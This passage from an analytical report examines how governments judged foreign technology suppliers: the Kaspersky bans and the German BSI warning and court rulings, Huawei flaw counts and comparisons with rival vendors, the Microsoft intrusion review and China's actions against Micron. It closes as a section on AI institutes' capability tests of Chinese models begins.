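Tatel had emphasised in 2018 that private customers could still buy Kaspersky's products. The Commerce Department banned those sales in June 2024. It used an executive order that lets it prohibit technology transactions with suppliers under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", and this was its first ban under the order, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024).

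The investigation took much longer than the one before the directive. The Justice Department asked for it in August 2021, and Commerce demanded documents from Kaspersky the following May. Commerce sent the company a proposed ban in October 2023 and considered its reply in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) prohibited new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September. The ban on updates also put pressure on existing customers to switch, because antivirus software soon loses much of its value without them.

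The ban did not cover purely informational services such as threat reports, training and consulting, although CISA says it has no exceptions. The department also added entries to the Entity List, the trade blacklist it had used against Huawei, in a separate rule listed in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security June 24, 2024* (2024). Kaspersky announced that it would begin closing its American business on 20 July because the business was no longer viable (International Trade Insights, 2024).

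The published reasons relied less on personal ties than the 2017 case had. The bureau mentioned that Eugene Kaspersky was a Russian citizen living in Russia, but said nothing about his education or his colleagues' careers. Its main points were that Russia had jurisdiction over the company, that the software could collect sensitive data, and that somebody could use it to install malicious programs or withhold protection. The company did not dispute that it was subject to Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with FSB requests. It and the bureau still disagreed about whether any safeguard could stop such a request from harming American customers.

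The bureau also wrote that the risks came from whether Russia could use the software to harm the United States, "not from whether Kaspersky's products are effective" at finding viruses. A better program might even be more useful to Russian intelligence, because more people would install it.

### Why Kaspersky's offers failed

Kaspersky had been offering to open itself to inspection since 2017. Security Affairs' *Kaspersky provided further details on NSA Incident* reported that the company was willing to show American experts its source code. Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative later included centres for reviewing that code, outside verification and storage of some customers' data in Switzerland. By 2024 the company was processing and storing threat data from North American users on Swiss servers.

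These measures addressed part of the problem. A source code review could reveal a crude back door if the inspectors could match the code to the program customers installed. Storing data in Switzerland would make it harder for the FSB to seize a server or intercept traffic on Russian networks, which had been among Homeland Security's concerns in 2017.

The bureau mentioned the Swiss servers only when explaining why it had legal authority over the company's transactions, and did not discuss publicly how far they reduced the risk. It rejected the changes to American operations and staffing that Kaspersky proposed in January 2024 on the general ground that employees in Russia would still have access to the technical systems. The same reasoning would apply to Swiss storage, since a server's location offers limited protection if someone in Moscow can log in to it.

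Kaspersky also argued that its staff in Russia could see only combined statistics or anonymous data. The bureau replied that these limits were internal policies, which the company's leaders could change at will. It added that the licence terms let the software collect device identifiers, locations and other details that together could identify a user. One service for finding lost devices could operate the camera. These points fairly answered Kaspersky's promise about privacy, though many companies' products collect similar information.

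The hardest objection for Kaspersky to answer was that it could help Russian hackers in ways that its safeguards against inserting malicious code would not prevent. Kaspersky could see from its software which programs its customers were running, and its worldwide virus research often gave it early knowledge of flaws in other firms' software. It could pass both kinds of information to Russian hackers. It could also delay sending certain customers the update that would allow their computers to recognise a new Russian virus.

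The bureau concluded that none of the measures aimed at protecting data would be "completely effective", even in combination. No supplier could meet that standard, because a determined engineer at any antivirus company could hide a flaw in its software. The bureau's case therefore depended heavily on the argument that a hostile government could give Kaspersky's engineers orders. It did not estimate, at least in public, how much risk would remain after the proposed measures. It also withheld the appendix containing its detailed response, which included confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a partial solution might have been good enough for some users, such as a home user whose data would not interest the FSB.

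### Could a technical evaluation have changed the result?

A technical evaluation could have strengthened the case against Kaspersky. If engineers had found the software searching for secret documents unrelated to viruses, the government would have had direct evidence of misuse. That evidence would have settled an argument that otherwise depended on newspaper reports and readings of Russian law.

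A clean inspection result would probably not have saved Kaspersky, because it would have covered only the software the inspectors saw. Inspections on HCSEC's cycle would have been far too slow, because Kaspersky could change KSN's rules for collecting files from one day to the next. Inspectors with enough staff and good automatic tools might check every update before release, but they would struggle to notice that Kaspersky had left out protection against a particular virus. As with Huawei, no inspection could reveal an order from the supplier's home government.

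Engineers could still have helped judge how much a different arrangement would reduce the danger. For example, an American company could have compiled the software from inspected source code, run the update servers and let nobody in Russia see customers' data. Evaluators could have tested whether those barriers worked. The government might then have accepted the product for some uses, though it would still have depended on Russian researchers to report new viruses promptly and honestly.

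The Commerce Department seems to have wanted a more complete separation. It objected that Kaspersky's proposals changed the American business "without severing" that business's ties to the company's foreign operations. In 2018 Kaspersky's lawyers had suggested that Congress could allow the software if the company stopped operating in Russia. That would have meant moving or replacing much of its workforce, and Eugene Kaspersky, its majority owner, would still have been a Russian citizen living in Russia.

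## Why did European governments reach different conclusions about Kaspersky?

European governments largely accepted the American argument about antivirus software and Russian law. They differed over whom Russia was likely to target and how much evidence they needed before acting. Britain kept Kaspersky away from its most sensitive government systems, and the Netherlands removed it from central government. Germany waited until Russia invaded Ukraine and then advised everybody to switch to other products. None of them published a flaw in the software to justify its decision.

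| Who acted | Date | Measure | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| British NCSC | December 2017 | Advice against Russian antivirus software | Government systems important to national security |
| Dutch government | May 2018 | Phase-out | Central government, with advice to vital services and defence contractors |
| European Parliament | June 2018 | Non-binding call for a ban | EU institutions |
| German BSI | March 2022 | Public recommendation to switch | All users |
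| Canadian government | October 2023 | Ban | Government mobile devices |
| Australian government | February 2025 | Ban | Federal government systems and devices |

### Britain's advice on sensitive systems

On 1 December 2017, less than three months after the American directive, Ciaran Martin of the NCSC wrote to the civil servants who run government departments. He advised against using Russian antivirus companies wherever Russian access to the information would endanger national security. For systems handling material classified SECRET and above, he wrote that "a Russia-based provider should never be used", as quoted by Solutions Review. The advice also covered a few departments with less secret but still sensitive work, such as defence and international negotiations.

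Martin did not want to drive Kaspersky out of Britain. Flood (2017) quotes him as saying that the NCSC was discussing a framework with the company "that we and others can independently verify". The NCSC wanted the framework to stop British data from reaching the Russian state. This resembled its approach to Huawei, but Kaspersky never got a British laboratory like HCSEC, and neither side appears to have published an agreed framework.

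SupplyChainBrain reported that the NCSC did not advise businesses to stop using Kaspersky. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, wrote that a product's country of origin was not the most important security concern. This makes sense for people whose files would not interest Russian intelligence, because ordinary criminals are a greater danger to them and any decent antivirus program helps against criminals.

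This approach is weak because attackers can harm people they have no interest in. In June 2017, hackers used updates to a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at companies far from Ukraine. Britain later blamed the Russian military for the attack. A hijacked antivirus update could do similar damage to ordinary users.

The government later repeated the advice in a written answer, published by Parallel Parliament, which expanded "AV" to "audio visual equipment" instead of "antivirus". The author evidently did not know the subject well.

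### The Dutch phase-out and the European Parliament

In May 2018 Ferdinand Grapperhaus, the Dutch justice minister, told parliament that central government would phase out Kaspersky's antivirus software as a precaution. He gave much the same reasons as the Americans and pointed to Russia's active cyber operations against Dutch interests. He also said that the government knew of no misuse of the software in the Netherlands.

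The Dutch accepted roughly the same facts as the British but applied the precaution to whole institutions, not just to their most sensitive information. Dutch ministries had to remove Kaspersky even from computers that held nothing secret. Recent experience may have made the Dutch more cautious. In April their military intelligence service had caught four Russian officers trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, though the public did not learn of this until October.

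The European Parliament made a much stronger claim. In June 2018 it passed a resolution on cyber defence that asked the EU institutions to ban programs "confirmed as malicious", and it gave Kaspersky as an example. The resolution was not binding, and it cited no evidence that anyone had confirmed Kaspersky's software as malicious. In April 2019, in reply to a question from a Belgian member, the European Commission said it had no evidence of potential problems with Kaspersky's products. That answer left the Parliament's word "confirmed" without support, though it did not show that the software was safe. The Dutch had avoided this mistake by calling their decision a precaution.

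### Germany's warning of March 2022

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is the country's technical authority on cyber security, and the Interior Ministry supervises it. In October 2017, after the press reports about the stolen NSA files, BSI told Reuters that it had no evidence of misconduct by Kaspersky or of weaknesses in its software, and no plans to issue a warning.

BSI changed its position on 15 March 2022, 19 days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to heise online's *Kaspersky*, it had never before publicly warned against a manufacturer's whole range of a type of product. The warning itself, BSI's *Virenschutzsoftware des Herstellers Kaspersky* (2022), is two pages long and rates the risk as "high". It argues as follows:

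1. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and a permanent, encrypted connection to its maker that customers cannot inspect, so they have to trust the maker.
2. Russia's military and intelligence activity, and its threats against the EU, NATO and Germany, created a considerable risk of a successful cyber attack with serious consequences.
3. A Russian manufacturer could attack its customers willingly or under compulsion. Somebody could also break into the company and use its products without its knowledge.

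The only new fact in BSI's argument was Russia's behaviour. BSI did not mention a vulnerability, a suspicious file transfer or a laboratory test. Russia's behaviour was a fair reason to reconsider, but BSI's engineers had no special expertise in predicting what Russia would do.

BSI thought that public authorities and critical infrastructure faced the greatest danger, and that private users were probably the least likely targets, though an attack could still harm them by accident. BSI told customers to assess their own situation and plan the change carefully, because a company that switched off its antivirus software without replacing it might have no protection. In its FAQ, BSI summarized this advice as "Ablösen statt Abschalten" (replace, don't switch off) and explained that the warning was not a ban.

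Kaspersky (2022) replied the same day, saying that BSI had decided "on political grounds", without the technical assessment the company had been requesting. BSI could hardly have completed a full assessment in under three weeks. It could have started one and reported later, but no such report has appeared.

Two weeks later the NCSC reconsidered its advice because of the same invasion. Levy wrote that the NCSC had no evidence that Russia intended to use commercial Russian products against Britain, but that this did not show Russia wouldn't do so. He urged public bodies, infrastructure operators and organisations helping Ukraine to reconsider their use of Russian technology, but said people with Kaspersky on their home computers could safely keep using it for the time being. BSI and the NCSC agreed about who was most at risk, but disagreed mainly about whether a small risk to everyone else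 justified telling them to switch products.

### When is an antivirus program a "security gap"?

Section 7 of the BSI Act, as it stood in 2022, allowed BSI to publicly name a product and its manufacturer if it had sufficient indications that a security gap in the product endangered information security. The act defines a security gap as any property of a program that outsiders could exploit to enter or influence a computer against its owner's will, which is broader than the correctable mistake engineers would normally take the term to mean. Even so, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) found it unclear which part of section 7 BSI had used, and noted that BSI had no proof of a concrete threat from Kaspersky's products.

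Kaspersky's German subsidiary applied to the administrative court in Cologne on 21 March for an urgent order to stop and revoke the warning. The court refused on 1 April. It reasoned that every antivirus program has the properties of a security gap because of its far-reaching rights on the computer, and that experts recommend such programs only because they trust the makers. Without that trust, the program is still a security gap but there is no longer a reason to recommend it. The judges thought Kaspersky no longer deserved this trust because its headquarters and many of its employees were in Moscow. Russian developers might misuse the software on their own initiative or under pressure, and the judges did not expect the Russian state to respect any law that protected the company.

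The court also considered Kaspersky's safeguards, but was not convinced that storing data in Switzerland would keep programmers in Russia from reaching it. It thought that permanently monitoring the source code and every update was practically impossible because there was so much code and it changed so often. HCSEC's experience suggests that this was a fair assessment of what inspectors could do, although the court made it without technical evidence from an inspection.

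The higher administrative court in Münster rejected Kaspersky's appeal on 28 April. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* reports that the court agreed antivirus programs contain security gaps because of how they work. The court said programs from all manufacturers had at some time malfunctioned and blocked computers, or sent data to their makers unnoticed. It saw the "sufficient indications" of danger in BSI's findings about the wider security situation. According to the court's press release, translated in BornCity's *OLG court ruling*, the warning was proportionate and not politically motivated, and BSI issued it solely to reduce the risk of attacks.

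If every antivirus program meets the first half of the test, only the second half can distinguish Kaspersky from its competitors. The courts based that distinction on the company's location and Russia's conduct. This is defensible for an urgent warning in wartime, because BSI would otherwise have to wait for an attack. But a supplier can do little about either factor and may find it very hard to get the warning withdrawn.

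Kaspersky next complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined on 2 June to hear the case (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2022). The lower courts had made only a summary review, as is usual in urgent cases, so Kaspersky first had to seek a full examination in ordinary proceedings. The court said that the software's actual security was relevant and that the lower courts still had to clarify the facts about it. It also found that Kaspersky had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The company's figures for lost sales differed considerably from those it had given the lower courts, and it did not plausibly explain why.

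The Constitutional Court therefore neither approved nor criticised the warning. Ordinary proceedings would have been Kaspersky's best chance to get a court to examine its products, but in early 2026 the Cologne court told heise online that it knew of no such case. The company may have feared losing on the legal test however well its software performed.

### What the released files show

The public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and the magazine Der Spiegel obtained almost 370 pages of BSI's files under freedom-of-information law and published their findings in 2022. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* summarises the broadcaster's account. BSI began discussing Kaspersky's products about a week after the invasion. The company then wrote to BSI asking for support, because worried customers wanted to know whether they could keep the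 software. Arne Schönbohm, BSI's president, told his staff not to answer.

The officials thought Kaspersky might no longer control its own software, because Russia did not respect the rule of law, but they also discussed the company's transparency centres as a point in its favour. The Interior Ministry became heavily involved and probably pushed for a warning.

On 14 March BSI told Kaspersky what it planned to publish and gave it three hours to respond. BSI sent the message to two shared mailboxes, according to B2B Cyber Security's *Research*, and received no answer in time. It published the warning the next day. Kaspersky said it had been offering BSI information and inviting it to carry out tests and audits since February, and that BSI had not accepted any of these offers.

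Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a professor of IT security law in Bremen, read the files for the journalists and concluded that BSI "clearly worked from the result", first settling on a warning and then looking for reasons. This would conflict with the BSI Act, which requires the agency to base its work on scientific and technical knowledge. Kipker thought it would have been better to warn against Russian products in general than to make an example of Kaspersky.

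The three-hour deadline is good evidence that BSI had decided before it heard from the company. A supplier could not prepare a serious technical answer in that time, and BSI would have had little time to read one. The files are less conclusive about how BSI reached its decision. Officials often draft a decision while they are still discussing the reasons, and BSI's main reasons, Russian pressure and the software's deep access, were obvious from the start. The ministry's involvement also has an innocent explanation, since the ministry supervises BSI and knows more about Russian policy.

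Some relevant evidence may also be missing. When BSI released the files to another applicant that August, it blacked out or removed classified passages about intelligence matters and the security of federal computers, according to its *Ihre Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2022). It also withheld business secrets because the third party concerned had refused consent. So BSI may have had intelligence about Russian plans that the public could not see, though the courts did not need such intelligence to uphold the warning.

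BSI's defence rests on the warning's reasoning and the two court decisions. Schönbohm stood by the warning at a conference after the court cases, and B2B Cyber Security reported his view that the Russian government could take control of Kaspersky or force it to cooperate. Heise online wrote in 2026 that nobody had substantiated the suspicion of political motives, and that other critics thought BSI had waited far too long. But the Münster court had ruled on the question of political motives in urgent proceedings, months before the journalists published the files.

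BSI warned against Kaspersky but not against Protelion (formerly Infotecs), a German company with Russian connections. When members of parliament asked why, the government said that a deeper investigation had not seemed necessary, partly because BSI had no information that the federal administration was going to use the product. That is a sensible reason to examine a widely used product first, but it does not show that Protelion's product can be trusted.

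### Why BSI kept the warning

Germany changed the law in December 2025. Section 13 of the new BSI Act requires BSI to remove a warning after six months unless it still has sufficient indications of danger. In January 2026, Kaspersky demanded that BSI take down the 2022 warning, then forwarded its letters to members of parliament.

The letters published with Jochen Michels in *Kaspersky-Warnung* quote the minutes of a BSI leadership meeting on 8 December 2025. Michels is Kaspersky's head of public affairs in Europe, so he had an interest in choosing the most damaging passages. In the minutes, one head of department says BSI should keep the warning because the facts had not changed and withdrawing it "would raise doubts without reason". The vice-president agrees that the reasons for the warning still exist. According to Michels, the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing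 it, and BSI's lawyers had pointed out the risk of a lawsuit.

The remark about raising doubts concerns BSI's reputation, which is not a ground for keeping a warning under section 13. The claim that the facts had not changed is a proper ground, and the war in Ukraine was still going on. The quoted passages don't show which reason mattered more. But if the department that knew the subject best recommended removal, BSI ought to explain publicly why its leaders disagreed.

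Kaspersky argued that the facts had changed in its favour. Nobody had reported an attack through its software in almost four years of war. Auditors had examined how it developed and released its virus databases between August 2024 and July 2025 and, by its account, found the process protected against tampering. A study commissioned by the Tyrol chamber of commerce in Austria found that Kaspersky met or exceeded the industry benchmark on 57 of 60 transparency and security criteria, the best result of any supplier in the study. Kaspersky also said that Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had listed two types of its security products at the "high" level.

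Good controls on updates make it harder for an intruder or a single disloyal employee to misuse the software, and BSI had mentioned the danger of intruders in 2022. The controls offer much less protection if the Russian state gives orders to the managers who run them. The lack of known attacks is reassuring, but an intelligence service might save such valuable access for a more important occasion, or use it without leaving traces that customers could find. If Kaspersky describes the Spanish listing correctly, Spain and Germany have reached opposite practical conclusions, perhaps because Spain was judging the products and Germany the country where their maker is based.

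BSI told heise online in early 2026 that its reasons had not changed and that it would keep the warning. Kaspersky has also lobbied to narrow the law so that BSI could warn only about flaws that a supplier can patch, according to Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), which was still current in June 2026. This would give suppliers a clear way to get a warning lifted, but it would also stop BSI from warning about a supplier because of the danger posed by its home government.

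### The later bans

In October 2023 Canada banned Kaspersky's software and the Chinese messaging app WeChat from government mobile devices. The government cited unacceptable risks to privacy and security but said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised government information through either product.

Australia followed on 21 February 2025. Stephanie Foster, the head of its Home Affairs department, ordered federal bodies to remove all Kaspersky products and web services from their systems and devices by 1 April, with limited exceptions for work such as law enforcement. She said the software posed an unacceptable risk of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage. Foster based the order on a threat and risk analysis that the government did not publish. Kaspersky complained that it had no chance to respond and that the decision lacked a technical assessment.

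Neither ban came with new technical evidence. The most specific public account of Kaspersky's software collecting secret government files is still the NSA incident reported in 2017.

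## Were domestic suppliers held to the same standard?

Domestic suppliers were mostly not held to the same standard. Britain had a laboratory to evaluate Huawei's products but none for Ericsson's, Nokia's or Cisco's. The United States came closest to this standard in 2024, when an official board publicly condemned Microsoft's security, but the board did so only after a break-in, and the government kept using Microsoft's products.

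Britain's last large telecoms manufacturer, Marconi, failed to win a share of BT's 21st Century Network in 2005 and soon sold most of its business to Ericsson. That left Britain without a large domestic supplier, so the question is whether it tested suppliers from friendly countries as thoroughly as it tested Huawei.

### What a count of flaws can show

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, but judging whether Huawei's equipment was worse than average requires comparing it with another supplier's product searched just as thoroughly.

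The number of flaws reported in a product depends on how thoroughly it was inspected, as well as on how many flaws it has. Suppose that router A contains 1,000 flaws and router B contains 2,000. Forty inspectors with the source code and specially written tools find 30% of the flaws in A and report 300. A few outside researchers without the source code find 5% of the flaws in B and report 100. Judged by the two reports alone, A would look three times as bad as B, although B has twice as many flaws.

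A second, independent search would help estimate how many flaws each router has. If a second team finds 100 flaws in router A and the first team had already reported 30 of them, the first team has probably found about 30% of the total. Its 300 flaws then suggest a total of about 1,000. If a second team finds 80 flaws in router B and the first team had reported only four of them, the first team has probably found about 5%, so its roughly 100 flaws suggest a total nearer 2,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. With software the estimate tends to be too low, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

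Derek Jones, who blogs about software research, asked for this kind of information when he criticised the Oversight Board's 2019 report. He wanted to know how many flaws HCSEC had found for its effort, how many of those others had also reported, and how Huawei compared with Cisco. He was wrong that the Board made no comparison with previous years, but it did not answer his other questions.

The number of reported issues in Huawei's products rose significantly in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that the NCSC attributed the rise to HCSEC's increasing effectiveness and to its analysis of some especially badly written components, rather than to a decline in the quality of Huawei's products. More effective testing would presumably have found more flaws in Ericsson's equipment too.

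### What officials said about Ericsson and Nokia

In June 2019, MPs asked Ericsson and Nokia whether they would accept a centre like HCSEC (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). Mikko Karikytö, Ericsson's head of network security, preferred a common international scheme for certifying equipment, but said the company would have to follow whatever model a market required. Steve Sampson of Nokia said nobody had asked his company to do this, and that it would do more testing if a country demanded it.

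The following month, the committee's chairman, Norman Lamb, suggested that the NCSC should examine other vendors as rigorously as it examined Huawei, according to Capacity Media's *Remove Huawei from network cores, MPs tell UK government*. The security duties in the 2021 Act cover every vendor's equipment, but they did not lead to published test results for Huawei's rivals like those the Oversight Board published for Huawei.

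NCSC officials publicly compared Huawei with its competitors. Ian Levy said Huawei's engineering was "like it's back in the year 2000", as quoted in Forces News' *'Shoddy' Security Risks Westminster Ban For Huawei Equipment, GCHQ Chief Suggests*. In June 2019 Reuters quoted him as saying that Huawei's security was "objectively worse" than that of its Western competitors, which were "less shoddy". Levy was well placed to judge, since the NCSC advised the operators that used all these suppliers, and the 70 copies of OpenSSL in one base station make his opinion easy to believe. But the public had to take the comparison on trust, because the NCSC published no measurements of the other suppliers to set beside the pages of them that HCSEC had published for Huawei.

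Huawei's competitors made elementary mistakes. In December 2018 an expired digital certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for most of a day on O2's British network, which served more than 30 million people. One accident is poor evidence about the general quality of Ericsson's code, but this one did more visible harm in Britain than any publicly known flaw in Huawei's equipment.

### Finite State's comparison

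The most detailed public comparison came from Finite State, an American security firm with a commercial interest in the subject. In June 2019 it published a study of Huawei's firmware, the software that a manufacturer installs on its devices. The firm's automated system unpacked 9,936 firmware packages for 558 Huawei business networking products, identified the open-source components inside them, and looked up each version in public lists of known flaws. It also searched for factory-set passwords, leftover encryption keys and unsafe programming.

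A typical package had 102 known vulnerabilities in its components, and 55% of the packages had at least one "potential backdoor". Finite State used that term for any built-in password or key that could give someone access, and said it could not tell whether Huawei had included them on purpose.

The study supports one of HCSEC's most troubling findings. Without access to Huawei's source code, Finite State found a function in Huawei's business products that was falsely presented as "safe". HCSEC had found the same kind of function in a base station.

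Even for one manufacturer, the measured rate of unsafe programming depends heavily on what the evaluators count. HCSEC found that about 11% of memory-copying calls on the Huawei circuit board it examined were unsafe, while Finite State's figure was 77%. They examined different products, and Finite State included code that Huawei had taken from other companies. Huawei also complained that Finite State had failed to recognise many of its safe functions.

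Finite State then compared one large Huawei network switch with one from Arista and one from Juniper, both American companies. The percentiles below rank each switch's firmware against the other firmware in Finite State's collection, and higher numbers mean more risk.

| Measure | Huawei CE12800 | Arista 7280R | Juniper EX4650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities | 152 | 109 | 23 |
| Built-in default logins | 3 | 0 | 0 |
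| Possible memory errors (percentile) | 99 | 81 | 38 |
| Unsafe function calls (percentile) | 70 | 77 | 69 |

Huawei's switch had the worst score in six of nine categories. But the gap in known vulnerabilities between the two American switches, Arista's and Juniper's, was twice as large as the gap between Huawei's and Arista's. A buyer who trusted these figures would choose Juniper and would have little reason to sort suppliers by nationality. The study covered only one switch from each company, so its figures can't support a general ranking. Its chart and table also give different figures for compiler safety features and put different companies last.

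Huawei (2019) objected that Finite State had compared hundreds of Huawei products with only one from each of two rivals, had left out Cisco, the market leader, and had used old versions, including a router package from 2016. Huawei also argued that a version number does not reliably show whether a flaw is present, because engineers may have fixed the code without changing the number, or left the faulty part out. It checked ten known flaws that Finite State had attributed to one router and said that six had no effect, two were already fixed and two were low risk.

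These objections to the counts are reasonable, though Huawei was checking its own products. Huawei also conceded that it used outdated components, confirmed that one reported weakness had existed until a fix in August 2018, and promised to delete leftover key files from a coming release. Finite State (2019) replied that it stood by its assessment.

Finite State had a commercial interest in alarming results because it sold the system it had used, and its report urged buyers to check firmware with automated tools of this kind. Technology Decisions' *Huawei devices pose a high security risk* noted that the firm was little known and that reporters had asked why it did not test Nokia or Ericsson, Huawei's main rivals and the companies most likely to replace it in mobile networks. The Cipher Brief's *Can Supply Chain Security be a Real Thing?*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, said that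 sources inside the Trump administration still cited the report as further evidence against Huawei.

### The American verdict on Microsoft

The strongest example of a state publicly judging a domestic supplier is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, much as air accident investigators study crashes. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies.

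In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes that prove a customer has already logged in. The key let them forge passes for other people's accounts.

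The board found a series of avoidable mistakes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand and had no system to replace them automatically. The key was meant only for personal accounts, but a flaw let it open government and business accounts too. Microsoft did not notice the theft until the State Department, which paid extra for detailed activity logs, spotted something odd in them. The company never established how the hackers got the key. It published a probable explanation in September 2023 and did not correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

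The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based this partly on a comparison with other large cloud companies, which had safeguards for their keys that Microsoft lacked. The Oversight Board never published such a comparison for Huawei. But the American board compared companies' practices, not their code, and it had no power to demand evidence, so it relied on what the companies chose to tell it. The board's deputy chair, who worked for Google, stood aside from the review because Google was a competitor.

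Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The government did not order agencies to remove Microsoft's products, even though foreign spies had stolen government email through the company's mistakes. In the Kaspersky case, Homeland Security had said that the law required "only the possibility of danger". But Microsoft was American, so Washington had no reason to think that the company's home government was hostile. Washington also depended so heavily on Microsoft that replacing it would have been slow, expensive and risky, much like removing Huawei from British fibre broadband.

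A supplier with a domestic headquarters can still carry jurisdiction risk. In July 2025 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Americans with security clearance supervised them, but often lacked the skill to tell whether the engineers' instructions were safe. Microsoft ended the practice for the department within days. A year earlier the US Commerce Department had rejected Kaspersky's proposed safeguards because staff in Russia would still have access to the company's systems.

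The review board did not last long enough to judge many more suppliers. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. Such a broad order is not good evidence that anyone was protecting Microsoft, but it stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that had broken into several large American telephone companies. American and allied agencies later listed known flaws that such hackers had used, including some in equipment from Cisco and other American makers. A finished review might have given the public an official account of how far American suppliers were to blame.

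### China's review of Micron

China has treated American suppliers in much the same way, with even less explanation. On 21 May 2023, after a seven-week review, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had "relatively serious" security problems. It told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator did not name a product, describe a flaw or say how an attacker might exploit one. Micron said that it did not know what the concerns were and that no customer had complained.

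Memory chips store data and have no network connection of their own, so they are not an obvious tool for spying. Storage drives are more plausible, since they contain small computers with their own firmware. In 2015 Kaspersky described how the Equation Group, which many believe is the NSA, could reprogram drives from more than a dozen brands, including Micron. This gave Chinese officials a real precedent to worry about, but not a good reason to single out Micron, because the technique worked on nearly every manufacturer's drives, including Samsung's.

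The timing suggests retaliation. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and in December it added Micron's Chinese competitor YMTC to the Entity List. The ban also did China little harm, because it could buy most of what it needed from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Micron estimated that about half its sales to customers based in China were at risk, or a little over a tenth of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying chips for Chinese data centres.

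Germany's warning about Kaspersky did not identify a flaw either, but BSI published its reasoning, and the company could challenge the warning in court. The Chinese regulator published only its conclusion about Micron, so its review is the weakest technical evidence among these public verdicts.

Beijing has since moved against other American companies. On 31 July 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. It pointed to proposals in the US Congress to require tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no test that found one. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using cyber security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, for fear that it could send confidential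 information abroad, which is essentially the argument the United States made against Kaspersky.

### American tampering with exports

China's fears have some basis, because American agencies have tampered with exported equipment. *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier, 2019) recounts a case from the Snowden papers on altered Cisco routers, in which the NSA intercepted routers on their way to the Syrian telephone company. The NSA did not need Cisco's help, and the company complained to President Obama when the practice became public in 2014. Inspecting Cisco's source code would not have revealed the tampering. Syria's engineers would have needed to compare the software on the delivered routers with the official release, and even that might have missed an added chip.

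The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, and the agencies rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality helped sales and misled customers who judged the company by its nationality.

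There is therefore stronger public evidence that the United States has tampered with exported communications equipment than that China has. This may partly be because nobody has released Chinese intelligence files on the scale of Snowden's. Much of the evidence about the United States is also old, which makes it a weak guide to what its agencies do now.

### When is unequal treatment justified?

The best defence of unequal treatment is that some suppliers' home governments pose a greater risk than others. Sweden and Finland are unlikely to order Ericsson or Nokia to shut down British telephones, but China might order Huawei to do so in a crisis. The NCSC's criteria for a high-risk vendor reflect this difference. Skilled inspectors were scarce, so it made sense to send them first to the supplier that worried Britain most.

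This defence depends on who is buying. For China, Micron and Nvidia are the suppliers whose home government might turn hostile. If Britain can justifiably avoid Huawei because of Chinese law, China can justifiably avoid American chips for similar reasons. Critics can still fairly object that the Chinese regulator announced serious technical problems without showing that they existed.

The defence also applies only to the decision about whom to trust. Ordinary flaws are just as useful to an attacker whoever made the equipment, and Salt Typhoon did not need a Chinese supplier to get into American networks. Britain had good reason to expect less jurisdiction risk when it replaced Huawei with Ericsson or Nokia, but the public had only officials' word that the new equipment was also better made. A government can apply the same tests to every large supplier, publish comparable results, and explain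 separately why it trusts one home country more than another.

HCSEC had about 40 staff, paid for by Huawei, and testing a few of its rivals' products would have needed far fewer, so cost was not a strong reason to leave out the comparison. Publishing flaws can help attackers, but the Oversight Board had handled that problem for Huawei by describing the kinds of flaw without giving their locations.

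## How rigorous are the AI institutes' tests of Chinese models?

CAISI has measured carefully what Chinese models can do, and British tests using different tasks have mostly produced similar results. Its findings on price, safeguards and censorship are less reliable. Some would change a good deal if it chose a different American model for comparison, and it reported one important safeguard finding without any comparison.

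Evaluators of AI models give a model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, and compare its score with other models' scores, rather than reading code as HCSEC's engineers did. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models by August 2026. UK AISI took part in the last of them.

| Date | Chinese models | American models compared | Main capability result |
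|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, but behind |
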